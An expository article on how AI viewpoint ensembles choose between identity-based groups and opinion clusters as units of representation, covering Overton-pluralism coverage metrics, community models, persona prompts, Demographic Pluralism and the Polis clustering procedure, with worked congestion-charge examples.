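# Identity-based groups and opinion clusters as units of viewpoint representation in AI ensembles

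## What the members of a viewpoint ensemble can stand for

A viewpoint ensemble is an AI system that answers a contested question by combining several outputs, each representing a different group of people. The outputs can come from several language models, or from one model run several times under different instructions. Each component is a *member* of the ensemble, and the kind of group it represents is its *unit of representation*. The two main candidates for this unit are identity-based groups and opinion clusters. An identity-based group consists of people who share a trait or affiliation defined independently of their views on the issue, such as women, Nigerians, Catholics, or the readers of a newspaper. An opinion cluster consists of people who responded similarly to a set of statements, whatever their identities. These units divide the same population differently, so the choice between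 them can change which views reach the reader and which groups those views are attributed to.

### Why use several members

A single answer usually leaves out most of the viewpoints in a disagreement. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 people in the United States about three contested questions each, from a set of 60. Participants wrote their own position, voted on one another's statements and rated how well the answers of eight language models represented them. The researchers grouped participants by their votes, and counted a viewpoint as covered when the people who held it rated an answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. The average model covered 39% of the viewpoints on a question, while 69% were covered by at least one of the eight models.

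The second number is an upper limit for those eight models, because nobody wrote the combined answer and asked participants to rate it. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better alone. Still, the gap between the two figures is the basic argument for an ensemble, because it shows that different models leave out different views. No single model led everywhere, either. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the 15 political questions but worst on the other 45 when larger viewpoints counted for more. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also reports that no model dominates across questions, though it favors picking the best model for each question over merging several.

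Adding more models to an ensemble soon does little to widen its range of responses. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) measured how much of the range of human responses five open models reached on three creative tasks, including writing Harry Potter fan fiction. The models reached between 35% and 47% on average, depending on the task, while a second human sample of the same size reached almost 90%. Pooling the models brought smaller and smaller gains and never closed the gap, which was widest for unusual responses. These figures do not carry over to political opinion, but the pattern suggests that a designer who wants members to differ has to make them differ on purpose, and so must decide what each one stands for.

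Other arguments concern the effect on the person asking. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, compared model answers with the claims people made in open discussions and found that models present fewer of those views once the user reveals a belief. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, argue from a literature review that a single authoritative voice discourages reflection, narrows users' beliefs and reduces cultural variety. They recommend showing several personas side by side. This is still a proposal, and they note that researchers mostly test pluralistic systems with automated metrics or expert ratings and seldom with users.

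A single model can also give a many-sided answer, perhaps a better one than an ensemble can. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained one small model to list perspectives, rewarding it for matching more of a reference set and for not repeating itself. It outperformed Modular Pluralism, an ensemble of models fine-tuned on the text of particular communities, by 19.1% in relative terms. But the question of what each perspective stands for also applies to a single model. The reference set here came from machine-generated perspectives that people had reviewed, and the trained model introduces each item in its list as the perspective of some named party.

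### Overton pluralism and the reasonable answer

Such systems aim for *Overton pluralism*. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of policy ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, adapted it to AI by distinguishing correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if somebody can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. The window for a question is the set of all its reasonable answers, and a response is Overton-pluralistic if it presents the whole set.

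An answer can meet that criterion through either evidence or support, so a little-known forecast can qualify on its evidence and a widely held moral objection can qualify on its support. Sorensen and colleagues also let designers impose restrictions, for instance on safety grounds, that can exclude even popular answers. They do not say how large a significant share is. A low threshold risks false balance, in which a fringe position gets the same space as a common one, while a high threshold removes minority views. To counter false balance, they suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they concede that language models do this poorly.

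With a window in hand, *coverage* is simple to define:

coverage = (reasonable viewpoints the answer represents) ÷ (all reasonable viewpoints on the question)

On gun control, for example, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only the demand for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would cover two of the six, for a score of 0.33. If each viewpoint is weighted by its share of participants, the same answer scores 0.66. The unweighted score follows from the definition of Overton pluralism, which depends on whether a view appears, not how common it is. Matching the shares of opinion is a separate goal, which Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism.

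A system can raise its coverage score by listing every view it can generate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the presented views that people support.

Neutrality doesn't guarantee coverage either, since a bland centrist answer can look unbiased and leave most positions out. Across seven models and 15 political questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that readers tended to judge the models with higher coverage as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, but a model with higher coverage is not necessarily seen as more neutral.

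### Identities and opinion clusters

Identity-based groups and opinion clusters differ in whether membership or opinions come first. For an identity-based group, the designer fixes membership and then finds out, or assumes, what the group thinks. For an opinion cluster, people first respond to statements. Their responses go into a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and an algorithm groups similar rows, as in the online deliberation tool Polis.

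Identity-based groups and opinion clusters are based on different evidence. According to Wu and Bodhwani, a descriptor such as nationality identifies who people are, whereas their recorded judgments are evidence of what they prefer. But people can vote only for statements that someone has submitted, and a cluster that an algorithm finds may not correspond to any lasting community.

Identities are either demographic or institutional. The philosopher Katherine Ritchie draws a similar distinction between organized groups, which have roles that people fill, and feature groups, whose members merely share a characteristic. Epstein (2017), in *What are social groups?*, objects that most real groups fit neither description. Legislatures, for instance, are highly organized but full of people working against one another. His objection is a good reason not to treat the distinction as a complete theory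 of groups. Viewpoint ensembles need only a narrower distinction, between groups that have a procedure for adopting an official position, such as churches, parties and trade unions, and groups that don't, such as women and people over 65. A member that claims to give "the view of women" can therefore only be summarizing individuals or guessing.

A group's official position, if it has one, may not match the views of the people in the group. In a February 2025 survey, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 84% of US Catholics think the church should allow birth control, 83% think it should allow in vitro fertilization and 68% think it should let women become deacons. All three views depart from church teaching. An ensemble member labelled "Catholic" could represent either church doctrine or the laity, and the choice would reverse its answers to these questions.

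The gap can arise from ordinary voting, even without a remote leadership. Suppose three officers of a motorists' association vote on whether city traffic does serious harm, and on whether serious harm would justify charging drivers. The first officer says yes to both and so favours a charge. The second agrees that traffic does serious harm but denies that this would justify a charge. The third thinks serious harm would justify a charge but denies that traffic causes it. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so if the association reasons from these premises, it will endorse a charge that two of the three officers oppose.

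Party and ideology are a mixed case because the identity is itself partly a bundle of opinions, but the label and the opinions are still distinct. Mason (2018), in *Ideologues without Issues*, used US survey data to separate people's sense of being liberal or conservative from their positions on issues, and found that the sense of identity can heighten polarization. Shared opinions can also create a group identity. Bliuc, McGarty and colleagues, in *Opinion-based group membership as a predictor of commitment to political action*, found in two small samples from Romania and Australia that identifying with a group formed around a shared opinion strongly predicted commitment to political action. *The likes that bind* describes experiments with opinions too novel to come from any existing identity. Agreement alone produced a stronger sense of belonging than people feel in groups that experimenters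 create arbitrarily.

An opinion cluster can become an identity over time, and a party label can be the name that an old opinion cluster acquired. How to classify a member of the ensemble still depends on how the designer selected the people it stands for. It represents an identity-based group if they were selected because they are registered with a party, and an opinion cluster if they were selected because they voted alike on the statements, even if nearly all of them turn out to belong to the same party.

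### A congestion charge and 100 residents

An invented example illustrates the two units. A city proposes a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy times, and 100 residents give their opinion. Sixty live in the city and 40 in the surrounding countryside.

| Position | Urban | Rural | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wants the charge | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| B: rejects the charge | 18 | 20 | 38 |
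| C: accepts it only with rebates | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Even the least common position has the support of 24 residents in 100, which is "a significant share" on any plausible reading, so all three positions are reasonable and fall within the window.

A designer who draws members by residence uses the table's columns and gets two members. The urban member represents 60 people, of whom 50% want the charge, 30% reject it and 20% want rebates. The rural member represents 40 people, of whom 20% want the charge, 50% reject it and 30% want rebates. A designer who draws members by position uses the rows and gets three members. Member A represents the 38 people who want the charge, 30 of them urban and 8 rural. Member B represents the 38 who reject it, 18 urban and 20 rural. Member C represents the 24 who want rebates, 12 from each place.

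The example simplifies both methods. Residence is one of many identities a designer might choose, and car ownership or income could matter more for this question. Real participants vote on dozens of statements rather than arriving already sorted into three positions, and the number of clusters depends partly on the algorithm.

### Coverage and resistance to stereotyping

A unit of representation has to pass two tests. The first is coverage, which is measured in the congestion charge example as a count out of three. The second is resistance to stereotyping, meaning that the answer should not credit a group with opinions its people do not hold, or present them as more uniform than they are. Sorensen and colleagues call this false uniformity "flattening" and warn that it is a risk whenever a designer defines an attribute too broadly. To avoid it, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic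 Pluralism*, generate several perspectives for each demographic group in their ensemble instead of one. Stereotyping can also mean inventing disagreement between groups, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing systems on questions that the groups answer alike.

A unit can pass one test and fail the other because coverage depends on which views appear in the answer, while stereotyping depends on which groups the answer attributes them to. An answer might report that urban residents want the charge, rural residents reject it and pensioners want rebates. This covers all three positions, but half of the urban residents do not want the charge, half of the rural residents do not reject it, and the table contains no information about pensioners. Wu and Bodhwani give a numerical example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other favour an option. A model that swaps the two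 figures gets the overall share right, at 50%, but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

An ensemble can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose hardly anyone who wants rebates votes, so the designer ends up with members for positions A and B only. Each member may report its own people's opinions faithfully, but the ensemble still covers only two of the three views. Changing the members' weights would not help, because neither holds the missing view.

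## How members are built around identities

A member can contribute only the views that its builder put into it or that its underlying language model already contains. Builders of identity-based members have looked for those views either in text that a group has produced, as with community models, or in what a language model associates with a description of the group, as with persona prompts. Demographic Pluralism, a method from September 2026, applies persona prompts across a whole population, which it maps with official statistics.

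### Community models

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *Modular Pluralism*. They began with a body of text for each community and a small open language model, Mistral-7B. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each body of text, which means continuing its training until it tends to write the way that text does. When a question arrives, every community model writes a comment on it. A separate main model, usually larger, reads the comments and produces the answer, in a way that depends on the purpose:

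- To present a range of views, the main model receives all the comments and summarizes them in one response.
- To answer from a standpoint that the user has named, it selects the comment that best reflects the standpoint and builds its response on that.
- To estimate how a population divides, it reads one comment at a time and gives a probability for each answer option. The system then averages the results.

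The average is

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

where dᵢ is the spread of answers that the main model gives after reading community i's comment, and wᵢ is the weight of that community. The weights add up to 1. In the congestion charge example, an urban member at 50% support and a rural member at 20%, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, give 38%, which is the true overall share. Feng and colleagues weighted all communities equally by default.

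The main model doesn't need retraining, so it can be a commercial system whose inner workings the builder can't access. The builder can also add a missing community without changing the others.

Three of the six default communities are left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and the other three are Reddit text with the same leanings. These are sources of text rather than demographic groups. The model for right-leaning news was trained on what journalists write, and its training data doesn't show who reads them or whether those readers agree. For a second set, the researchers divided CultureBank, a collection of texts on cultural norms, by continent and trained one model on each part, so a single Asian model represents both Japan and India.

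The coverage test used 3,132 situations, such as taking down the web forum 4chan. Each came with a list of values at stake, such as free speech, and a classifier checked whether any sentence of an answer expressed each value. With Modular Pluralism, the share of values covered rose by an average of 68.5% in relative terms. The starting point was low, and the gain depended heavily on the main model. With Llama 2, coverage rose from 19% to 36% in the largest version but fell from 17% to 15% in the smallest.

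Much of what the members contribute is lost in the summary. On average, only 51.2% of their comments were reflected in the final answer, even though a single matching sentence was enough to count. The figure was 57.7% for the Reddit models and 44.7% for the news models. In addition, 33.8% of the sentences in the answers matched no member's comment. In one example, about putting an injured animal out of its misery, all six members accepted euthanasia in at least some cases. The main model broadened the answer by adding the objection that people have no business deciding when an animal's life should end, a view that no community in the ensemble had expressed. Ghosh and colleagues point to a related risk that, without suitable interface design, the varied output of such systems collapses into a single voice before it reaches the user.

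An outside test found the same bottleneck. In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) applied Modular Pluralism to health questions with eight main models. Together, the members' comments covered 47.8% of the relevant values, but the instruction-tuned models' final answers covered only 15% to 25%. Prompting the same main models to reflect diverse views, without community models, did better in all eight cases. ChatGPT, for instance, covered 32% of the values that way and 18% as part of the ensemble. Some of the gap may be due to length, because the measure favours longer answers and ChatGPT wrote about twelve sentences alone but only five when summarizing. But human judges also preferred the answers from prompting alone more often than not.

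The other weak point is the text used to build the members. Feng and colleagues compared the system's predictions with real survey answers from different countries, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they diverge. The improvement was largest for the United States, at 25.8%, and smallest for Nigeria, at 9.3%, as one would expect when the text is mostly American news and forums. Builders can modestly reduce such gaps by adding members. An Asian member brought the predictions for Japan and India 5.2% closer to the surveys on average, and an African member brought those for Nigeria and Kenya 6.7% closer. Neither addition harmed the predictions for other countries.

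Wu and colleagues asked the six default members a survey question from Pakistan about whether the environment should take priority even at the cost of growth and jobs. Despite the members' political labels, their answers showed almost no political variety. Five agreed, including the one trained on right-leaning news, and the sixth replied that it was an AI language model with no country of origin. No member expressed the view of the 39% of Pakistanis who disagreed in the actual survey.

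### Persona prompts

Persona prompting requires no training or community text. The builder writes a description, such as "a retired Catholic woman in Ohio", and tells a general language model to answer as that person. This takes minutes, and on one measure the results are nearly as good. When Shetty and colleagues replaced the six community models with six prompted roles chosen to suit each health situation, the share of values covered by the comments fell from 47.8% to 44.2%. With ten roles, the comments covered 49.4%.

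To make personas resemble a population, a builder has to decide which traits go together. For *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2025) started from the US Census Bureau's public microdata, which are survey records of real individuals. These records show how traits combine in one person, whereas ordinary census tables mostly give separate totals, such as how many people are over 65 and how many have a degree. The researchers sampled traits from the records and had GPT-4 discard inconsistent profiles, about 8.5% of the total. They then added personality scores drawn from published frequencies, and values and quirks from a list they compiled by hand. Finally, GPT-4 filled in open-ended details such as lifestyle. They built the resulting 1,586 personas to test AI systems, but the personas could also serve as members of an ensemble.

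To check the role-playing, the researchers recruited 80 people, assigned each person one of 20 personas, and compared their choices with those of language models playing the same personas. GPT-4 mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But the human participants were imitating the personas too, so high agreement shows only that they and GPT-4 imagine a given persona in much the same way. They could agree just as closely if both relied on the same stereotype.

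Comparisons with people who have the traits are less encouraging. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), adding a persona barely changed how closely two small models matched survey respondents. For people aged 60 and over, one model's similarity score went from 0.374 to 0.367 and the other's from 0.396 to 0.405, while random guessing scored 0.273. Larger models may benefit more from the same description, but the accuracy of a persona prompt is still limited by how well its traits predict people's answers.

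Training on a community's own material also appears to teach a model things that a prompt doesn't. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities and tested whether models could tell highly upvoted comments from ordinary ones. They scored each model by how often it ranked a highly upvoted comment above an ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best of the trained models scored 0.74, while the best of the prompted models scored 0.62, even with the community's description and the preceding comment in its prompt. Without such context, prompted models rejected over 80% of the comments that communities valued, often because they missed inside references and casual humour.

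This supports community models, though less strongly than the headline gap suggests. A single model trained on all 15 communities together scored 0.73, so most of the advantage seems to come from learning what Reddit users in general upvote. The models were also tested on recognizing valued comments, and a model that does this well may still be poor at writing them.

### Demographic Pluralism

A single persona gives only one view for its group and doesn't show how many such groups a country contains. Wu and colleagues address both problems with Demographic Pluralism, a four-step method. It needs only a question, a country and that country's population statistics, with no fine-tuning or survey answers.

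1. *Choosing traits.* Age and gender always count. A language model adds education, religion or ethnicity if it judges them relevant to the question in that country.
2. *Building groups.* The system lists every combination of the chosen traits and estimates each one's share of the population. It drops combinations with a share of zero, and a language model then removes those it considers implausible.
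3. *Generating perspectives.* For each group, a language model invents a typical person and writes one to three opinions which that person might plausibly hold.
4. *Combining answers.* A model answers the survey question from each perspective by giving a probability for every option. The system averages these within each group and then across groups.

For a Belgian question about whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, the relevant traits were age, gender, education and religion. One group consisted of Christian men aged 15 to 64 with a degree. The method gave the group's typical person, Pieter, two opinions, that Germany ignores small states like Belgium and that its influence is about right. On average, the method keeps about 32 groups per question and country and generates about 88 perspectives. The median is 16 groups, lower than the average because a few cases have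 hundreds.

In symbols, the predicted share for answer option o is

P(o) = Σᵢ wᵢ × (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ(o)

where Pᵢⱼ(o) is the probability of that option from perspective j in group i, mᵢ is the number of perspectives in the group, and wᵢ is the group's weight. Dividing by mᵢ keeps a group from gaining influence merely because the model wrote more opinions for it.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 28,763 question-country pairs from international surveys, and separately on a health subset. Across four language models, its distance from the real answers was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than that of Modular Pluralism. The table gives the distances for the full set, with all groups weighted equally.

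| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming only the country | 0.322 | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.408 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
| Demographic Pluralism | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |
| Several views, no demographic groups | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.315 |
| Demographic groups, one view each | 0.306 | 0.340 | 0.385 | 0.396 |

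The last two rows are the most informative for anyone choosing a unit of representation. Removing the identities and simply asking for several views from the country did less damage than keeping the identities and allowing each only one view. With a single view per group, the method even fell behind Modular Pluralism on three of the four models. Identities did help, but mainly once the members of a group could disagree with one another. (Health questions were a partial exception, since with Mistral-7B the version with one view per group did best.)

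The improvement also holds within the groups. The researchers could reconstruct real answers from individual survey records for 79% of the groups. Generating several perspectives instead of one cut the average distance to these answers from 0.381 to 0.267, so errors cancelling out between groups do not fully explain the accuracy of the national totals.

Weighting each group by its estimated share of the population gave slightly worse results than weighting all groups equally, apparently because the predictions for larger groups were less accurate. Wu and colleagues caution against treating equal weights as a general rule. Where real survey answers are available, training a model on them can work better than Demographic Pluralism. Mistral-7B trained this way scored 0.217 on questions it had not seen, against 0.292 for Demographic Pluralism, but the same training did worse on the other three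 models.

These tests measure how well a method reproduces the shares of opinion across a survey's fixed options, not whether it finds all the reasonable views. For example, a survey that offers only yes and no cannot record that a resident would accept a congestion charge only with rebates.

### Traits, intersections and texts

Builders face the same decisions with all three constructions, though the decisions are less obvious in some. One is which traits to use. Demographic Pluralism divides age into only two bands, 15 to 64 and 65 and over, so a schoolchild and a 60-year-old manager can be in the same group. Adding traits does not by itself solve the problem. Using all five for every question, relevant or not, raised the distance on health questions from 0.255 to 0.353 with Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.268 to 0.280 on the full set. Castricato and colleagues got their best results by having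 a model first summarize the parts of a persona that were relevant to the question. Age, which Demographic Pluralism always includes, was among the details those summaries most often omitted.

Intersections of traits are harder to weight because national statistics usually give one trait at a time. Demographic Pluralism therefore multiplies the shares as if the traits were independent. Suppose that 60 of the 100 residents in the congestion charge example live in the city and 50 own a car. Multiplying the shares gives 30 car owners in the city. If most car owners live in the countryside, the true number might be 15, and urban drivers would get twice the weight they should.

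The plausibility filter, which is meant to catch the worst errors of this kind, can introduce others. For the Belgian question, it kept groups of working-age Muslims with upper secondary education or less but no Muslims with a degree, although such people exist. By the method's multiplication, male Muslim graduates of working age would make up about 1.0% of the population, more than the 0.8% for Muslim men with upper secondary education, whom the filter kept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can exclude real minority intersections.

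Microdata like those behind PERSONA avoid the multiplication because they record traits as they occur together. But PERSONA's personality scores and values came from other sources, and Castricato and colleagues found it difficult to combine them realistically with the other traits. Their personas also cover only the United States. A community model needs a separate body of text for each intersection, which is why Feng and colleagues list intersectional communities as an open problem.

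Whose views a member represents depends on who wrote the text it is built from. News articles represent journalists and editors, and forum posts represent the people who post. Upvotes add the judgement of those who vote, but many readers neither post nor vote. A member built with a persona prompt draws on whatever the language model's training data contained about the group, including what outsiders wrote, so the method is not necessarily neutral even though nobody selects any text.

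### Doctrine or adherents

When a group has an official position, builders must also choose whether the ensemble member representing it follows that position or the views of the group's people. They sometimes make this choice without saying so. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a test persona for someone who subscribes to Christianity, and the prompt tells the model always to answer yes to statements that align with Christian doctrine. That is harmless in a study of how to steer models, but in a viewpoint ensemble the same prompt would leave out every Christian who departs from doctrine.

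An existing chatbot for Catholics, Magisterium AI, comes close to a member that follows doctrine on purpose. Brasch reports in *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* that its only sources are 27,000 documents connected to the church. *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (Ang, 2025) describes it as combining several AI technologies with a large database of Catholic knowledge. Its founder plans to launch a second platform, Ephrem AI, in 2027, according to ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026).

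The advantage of such a member is that anyone can check its answers against the documents, though doing so takes care. Pew Research Center notes that priestly celibacy is a church discipline and not, strictly speaking, a doctrine, and that the church accepts natural methods of spacing births but rejects contraceptives. A member that simply reported "Catholics oppose family planning" would misstate both church teaching and lay opinion.

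Building a member to represent a religion's adherents requires evidence about those people and a rule for who counts as an adherent. Pew Research Center found that 59% of US Catholics want the church to ordain women as priests, but 56% of those who attend Mass weekly do not. Narrowing "Catholic" to weekly attenders therefore reverses the majority on ordination. The majority still favors allowing birth control, which 72% of weekly attenders and 90% of other Catholics support. Views also differ by party. Three-quarters of Catholic Democrats would prefer a more inclusive church even if that meant changing some teachings, compared with 45% of Catholic Republicans.

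Prompting a model to play an adherent is a poor substitute for evidence from real adherents. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reports that real people lose confidence in a religious belief when an expert cannot explain it, while models answering as those people do not. All six models showed this pattern, although they gave religious beliefs low credence when asked for their own view. This may be because religious writing treats mystery as an acceptable answer, so the model plays a firmer believer than the person it imitates.

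The safest design has one member for a religion's doctrine and another for its adherents, with names such as "Catholic teaching" and "US Catholics". On women priests, the second member would also have to give the figure for weekly attenders, because most of them disagree with the majority of US Catholics.

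## How opinion clusters are computed from votes

Opinion clusters group people by their votes instead of by a label. The best-known tool for computing them is Polis, an open-source web application that governments, activists and researchers have used since its launch in the 2010s. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used the same type of clustering to find the viewpoints in their benchmark.

### Statements and votes

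In the procedure that *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes, an organizer sets a topic and usually supplies some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to each other, but they can submit short statements of their own for others to vote on.

Polis records votes in the vote matrix as +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Many cells stay empty because few people vote on every statement. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) audited 119 Polis conversations containing almost 6.9 million votes. In conversations where organizers kept admitting new statements, the median participant voted on about 15% of those available. Polis fills each empty cell with the average of the votes cast on that statement.

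Polis also leaves out people who cast fewer than seven votes, since they would otherwise clump together in the middle of the results. Small and colleagues call the cutoff "somewhat arbitrary". Gelauff reports exceptions for people who at some point had voted on every available statement and for very small conversations.

The *Polis Opinion Matrix*, a documentation page from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, confirms that the clustering involves no language processing. Polis can therefore work in any language, but it also treats two versions of the same statement as separate statements.

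### From votes to groups

Each participant is now a row of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per statement. Nobody can picture a space with 98 dimensions, so Polis reduces it to a flat map using principal component analysis (PCA). This technique finds the direction along which participants differ most, called the first component. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for most of the remaining differences. The two directions together define the plane that loses the least information, in the sense of minimizing

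Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is participant i's original position and x̂ᵢ is the nearest point on the plane. People who vote alike usually end up close together on this map, which is the opinion space that Polis displays.

People who skipped many statements land too close to the centre because their empty cells are filled with averages. To compensate, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that the person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements therefore ends up twice as far from the centre as they would without the correction. Small and colleagues admit that this correction is makeshift.

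The next step is k-means, an algorithm that divides the points on the map into k groups. It begins with k provisional centres and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its people, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The aim is to minimize the within-group variation,

Σ₉ Σᵢ∈₉ ‖xᵢ − m₉‖²

where m₉ is the average position of group g and the inner sum runs over its members. (For speed, Polis first sorts people into as many as 100 tiny clusters and then groups those.)

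Someone still has to choose k. Within-group variation can't settle the matter, because it keeps falling as the number of groups rises and reaches zero when everybody has a group of their own. Polis uses the silhouette score instead. For each person, let a be the average distance to the others in the same group and b the average distance to the people in the nearest other group. The person's score is

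(b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

which approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and is negative for someone who sits closer to another group. Polis tries values of k from 2 to 5 and picks the one with the highest average score. The same value has to win four times in a row before the display changes, so that the number of groups doesn't flicker as votes come in.

Small and colleagues illustrate the result with a consultation on whether and how Uber should operate in Taiwan. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. Polis found two groups, one favourable to Uber and one opposed. The first component, which separated the groups, accounted for 22% of the variation in votes. The second accounted for 6.2% and mostly tracked attitudes to regulation.

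The map showed about 28% of the variation, and k-means used only the map. A disagreement that lies mainly in the other 72% can't produce a group, however strongly people feel about it. Some of that 72% is presumably noise, but the percentages alone aren't enough to tell how much.

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) questions all three steps. Filling in missing votes attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. PCA was not designed for binary data such as agree/disagree votes. K-means minimizes the total squared distance to the group centres, so it can leave some people far from the centre of the group that is supposed to represent them. Grossi points to fairer clustering methods as alternatives, but which kind of fairness a deliberation needs is still an open question.

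### Six people, four statements

A small example makes the procedure easier to follow. Suppose six residents vote on these statements about traffic:

1. The city should charge drivers to enter the centre.
2. There are too many cars in the centre.
3. Driving into the centre should stay free.
4. Buses should run all night.

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
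| P1 | + | + | − | − |
| P2 | + | + | − | 0 |
| P3 | + | + | − | + |
| P4 | − | − | + | + |
| P5 | − | − | + | 0 |
| P6 | − | − | + | − |

The votes in each column average zero, so the variation in a column is the sum of its squared votes. The variation is 6 for each of the first three statements and 4 for the fourth, or 22 in total.

Votes on the first three statements always move together. Anyone who agrees with the first also agrees with the second and rejects the third, so PCA combines them into a first component that accounts for 18 of the 22 units. Votes on statement 4, about night buses, are unrelated to the rest, so the second component consists of that statement alone and accounts for the other 4 units. On the map, P1 to P3 and P4 to P6 form two vertical lines on opposite sides. The lines are about 3.5 units apart, while neighbours within a line are 1 unit apart.

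The best division into two groups puts P1 to P3 in one and P4 to P6 in the other. It leaves 4 units of within-group variation, all of it about buses, and has an average silhouette score of 0.64. The best division into three groups splits one person off from either of these groups. It scores 0.39, counting a person alone in a group as zero, as is usual, so two groups is the better choice. Gelauff found that Polis considers more than two groups only when there are enough people, so it would have reported two here regardless of the scores.

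To describe a group, Polis looks for statements on which its members vote differently from everybody else. It estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement as

(1 + number who agree) ÷ (2 + number who voted)

and divides this by the same estimate for people outside the group. For P1 to P3 and the first statement, the estimates are 4/5 inside the group and 1/5 outside it, a ratio of 4. For night buses both estimates are 2/5 and the ratio is 1, so that statement says nothing distinctive about the group. Polis also calculates a group-informed consensus score, which is high for statements that every group tends to support.

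Filling in a missing vote can misrepresent a person's view. Suppose P2 in the example never saw the first statement. The other five votes on it are two agreements and three disagreements, which average −0.2, so Polis would enter a slight disagreement for P2, who would have agreed. P2's other votes still put them in the right group here, but people who vote on a small share of the statements have far fewer votes to offset the error.

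### One statement in seven wordings

Suppose participants submit the statement about night buses in seven different wordings, and each person votes the same way on all seven. No one's opinions have changed, but the matrix now has ten columns instead of four, and seven of them are about buses.

Within each original group, people still agree completely on the first three statements. Their disagreement about buses now counts seven times, so the within-group variation rises from 4 units to 28. A different split puts P3 and P4, the two people who want night buses, in one group and the other four in the second. Both groups then contain supporters and opponents of the charge, which adds 18 units of variation. Each of the seven wordings of the bus statement adds only 1 unit, for a total of 25.

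| Groups | Night buses once | Night buses in seven wordings |
|---|---|---|
| P1–P3 and P4–P6 | 4 | 28 |
| P3, P4 and everyone else | 19 | 25 |

With w wordings, the sum of squared distances to the cluster centres is 4w for the original split and 18 + w for the new one. The two tie at six wordings. At seven, the new split has the lower sum, so the conversation divides over buses instead of the congestion charge. But a mirror-image split that isolates P1 and P6, the two people who oppose night buses, also has a sum of 25, so k-means can return either one depending on its starting point.

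An ensemble with one member for each group would also change. Its two members would now represent people who support night buses and people who oppose them or don't mind, rather than supporters and opponents of the charge.

The example is extreme, since real rewordings rarely get identical votes. For example, opponents of Uber in the Uber consultation tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve. Duplicates are still a practical problem, and Small and colleagues note that people become more likely to submit them as a conversation grows. The moderators in Taiwan removed statements that repeated an existing sentiment. Gelauff suggests recording which statements were derived from others, and reports that in early simulations, accounting for this could change the clusters quite a bit.

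Removing every duplicate isn't obviously right either. Seven statements about night buses may come from seven people who care about the subject or from one person who wrote them all, and the vote matrix looks the same in both cases. Small and colleagues plan to let participants mark a statement as important, which would measure more directly what people care about.

### Who writes the statements and who votes

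Organizers also write some of the statements that participants vote on. In Gelauff's audit, they wrote a median of 23 before voting began, and these made up 17.6% of all statements by the end of the median conversation. Participants disagreed in 29.4% of their votes on these opening statements, compared with 17.0% for statements written by other participants. Because PCA is based on differences between participants' votes, statements that divide participants can influence the map disproportionately.

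Organizers also decide which statements to admit. About half of the conversations with a known moderation policy (59 of 115) used strict moderation, under which nobody sees a new statement until the organizer approves it. When an organizer rejects a statement that people have already voted on, Polis sets those votes to zero in the clustering.

The software also influences the votes by choosing which statement to show next. For most of 2018 to 2025, it favoured statements that were new, separated people on the map, or attracted agreement. After ten votes, a statement everyone agreed with had 121 times the priority of one everyone disagreed with, other things being equal. A programming error then made the selection roughly uniform from March 2025 to July 2026. Two otherwise identical conversations could therefore have collected quite different votes depending on when they took place.

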